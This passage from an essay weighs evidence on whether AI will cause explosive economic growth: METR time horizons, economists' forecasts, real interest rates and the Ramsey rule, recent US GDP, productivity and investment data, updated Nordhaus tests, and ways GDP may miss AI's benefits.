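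AI has therefore probably already passed the slow scenario on software, four years early. If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach five working days within about two months. That alone would not meet the moderate scenario, which requires AI to do almost all five-day freelance jobs instead of half. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike many jobs for real clients, and they involve no robots.

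Economists who took the survey today would probably think rapid progress more likely, but it is less clear that they would expect much faster growth. In February 2026, a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents did, but its growth forecasts were almost the same.

### The argument from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices may be a better guide than surveys to what people expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would already be high.

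If you expected to be ten times as rich in ten years, an extra thousand dollars would be worth much less to you then than now, so you would save less and perhaps borrow. If most people expected this, interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. The same would happen if people expected AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be useless.

Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule, which in a simple form is

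real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person + yearly risk of death

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of death, the real interest rate is about 3 per cent when growth is 2 per cent and about 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent.

Investors are uncertain, however, which weakens the signal. The table uses the same assumptions to calculate the real interest rate on a ten-year bond if investors see some chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 per cent after five years.

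| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| Certain | 16.3% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate by less than a percentage point, far less than a tenth of the effect of certainty. This is because investors value the bond mainly for what it pays if explosive growth doesn't happen, when they are still relatively poor and the payment matters more to them.

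Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results when they used professional forecasts of inflation to calculate real rates in 89 countries. This is reasonable evidence that expected growth affects interest rates, but all the growth rates in the data were ordinary, and many of the periods overlap.

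Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because economic growth "is not really one thing". The theory assumes that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, which would be true if AI only gave them more of what they already have. But if AI led to new goods that people badly wanted, such as a drug that slowed ageing, they might save more now to buy them. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs would also have a reason to save.

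Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth could raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer real interest rates as a measure of what markets expect from AI.

### What interest rates imply now

In an online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly mistaken.

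Rates are no longer so low. The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91 per cent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95 per cent a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Thirty-year bonds without inflation protection yielded about 5.3 per cent in late November, 0.6 percentage points more than a year earlier (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026).

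The simple formula gives a real yield of just under 3 per cent for ordinary growth. If investors saw an even chance of explosive growth within ten years, the yield should be several percentage points higher. A 10 per cent chance would be much harder to detect, because a small change in investors' impatience would have the same effect on the yield. Ten-year bonds also provide little evidence about growth after 2036.

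Several other things could explain the recent rise in yields. American consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent over the year to October, and the central bank may raise interest rates in response, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Inflation-linked bonds protect investors against higher prices, but their yields can still rise when a central bank raises interest rates. Governments also have growing debts to finance. AI itself may be raising interest rates simply because companies are borrowing to build data centres.

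### Growth today

The IMF estimates that world output grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025 and expects it to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The IMF expects US output to grow by 2.3 per cent in both years. The AI boom has offset some of the damage from high oil prices, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026. The forecast for 2027 assumes that demand for AI will cool and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March.

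Quarterly figures can look much more dramatic. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1 per cent over the quarter itself. The first estimate of the third-quarter rate was 3.4 per cent. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was 0.2 per cent.

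### Building AI and using it

AI can raise output when companies build data centres and power plants for it, or when people use it to produce more. Explosive growth depends on the second, because a data centre counts as output when it is built, even if nobody finds a good use for it.

Much of the recent growth came from investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. Business investment as a whole grew at 12.7 per cent, the fastest pace since 2020.

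These rates exaggerate the effect on American GDP because many of the chips come from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $40 million. World output includes the chips wherever they are made. Construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If the company builds an identical data centre every year, GDP stays higher but doesn't keep growing.

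The effect of using AI should appear in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
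| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9 |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before, but no faster than was usual over the past 80 years. The improvement began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of it. The jump in the third quarter might be an early effect of AI, but the first estimate was only 3.6 per cent, and figures for single quarters are unreliable. Productivity in companies outside finance rose by a more impressive 5.0 per cent over the year, while in manufacturing it fell slightly.

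Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment, even if nobody has found a better way to use it. Some of the recent gain may therefore come from the investment boom.

The time horizons METR measures have been growing about tenfold a year, while productivity grew by 2.4 per cent. Firms may need time to put new AI systems to work, in which case faster growth could follow soon. Or AI may be improving mostly at tasks that make up a small part of the economy. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

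### Updating Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus looked for early signs of accelerating growth and mostly failed to find them. The signs come from a growth model in which machines become better and cheaper and can easily replace workers. In this model, firms spend a growing share of their money on machines, so capital's share of income rises. Investment grows faster than output, and productivity and wages grow at increasing rates.

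The latest figures allow a rough update.

| Sign | Latest American figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.4% over the past year, against a long-run average of 2.2% | Not clearly |
| Wages grow faster | Hourly pay up 0.7% over the past year, after inflation | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes |
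| Investment outpaces output | Business investment growing at 12.7% and GDP at 3.4%, in the first estimate for the third quarter | Yes, for now |

The fall in labour's share is the most interesting result, because one would expect it if machines were replacing workers. But labour's share can also fall when high prices or a lack of competition raise profits. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose by 18.7 per cent over the year. In the earlier data that Jones and Tonetti used, the share of income earned from computers had also been falling, so computers were probably not the main reason for the long decline in labour's share.

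Labour's share is also still far from the level at which growth explodes in these models. If it fell by one percentage point a year, workers would still receive more than 40 per cent of business income in ten years.

Investment is a weak test on its own. Railway companies also invested heavily in the nineteenth century, and a boom can end if the expected profits don't arrive. The wage figure is evidence against a singularity in Nordhaus's model, though other models predict explosive growth with falling wages.

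### What GDP could miss

Some of AI's benefits might never appear in these statistics. Suppose someone uses a free chatbot to write a legal letter instead of paying a lawyer $300. Measured spending on legal services falls by $300, although the person still gets the letter. If the lawyer finds other work, GDP recovers, but it never includes the value of the free letter.

Improvements in quality cause a similar problem. If an AI subscription costs $20 a month in two successive years, it counts as the same amount of output unless statisticians estimate how much better the service has become. That is difficult because a model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily worth ten times as much. New goods are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price, so De Long adjusted his historical series by guesswork.

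GDP can also grow slowly because the products that improve fastest become cheap. Statisticians weight each product's growth by how much people spend on it. Suppose AI services make up 2 per cent of spending, and each year their quantity doubles while their price falls by three-quarters. Spending on them then halves every year. They add about 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, half a point in the second and a quarter in the third. Even if this went on forever, it would raise total output by only about 2 per cent.

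The falling weight reflects how little people would pay for more of something they already have in abundance, which is the weak-link argument expressed in prices. So, unlike the free letter, it is not really an error.

Mismeasurement could easily hide a percentage point or two of growth, but it is unlikely to hide explosive growth for long. If true growth were 30 per cent a year and measured growth 3 per cent, the statistics would be missing more than two-thirds of all output after five years. For that to happen, nearly all the improvement would have to be in things that were free or hard to value. If an economy were rapidly building factories, robots and power plants, even today's statistics would show it.

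In a more radically changed world, GDP might stop being useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, mentions respondents who wondered whether production in space would count as American, or whether the United States would still exist. Physical quantities, such as electricity use, would be easier to compare. The surveyed economists expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from about 1 per cent in 2024 to 4 per cent in 2030, or to 7.4 per cent if AI progress was rapid.
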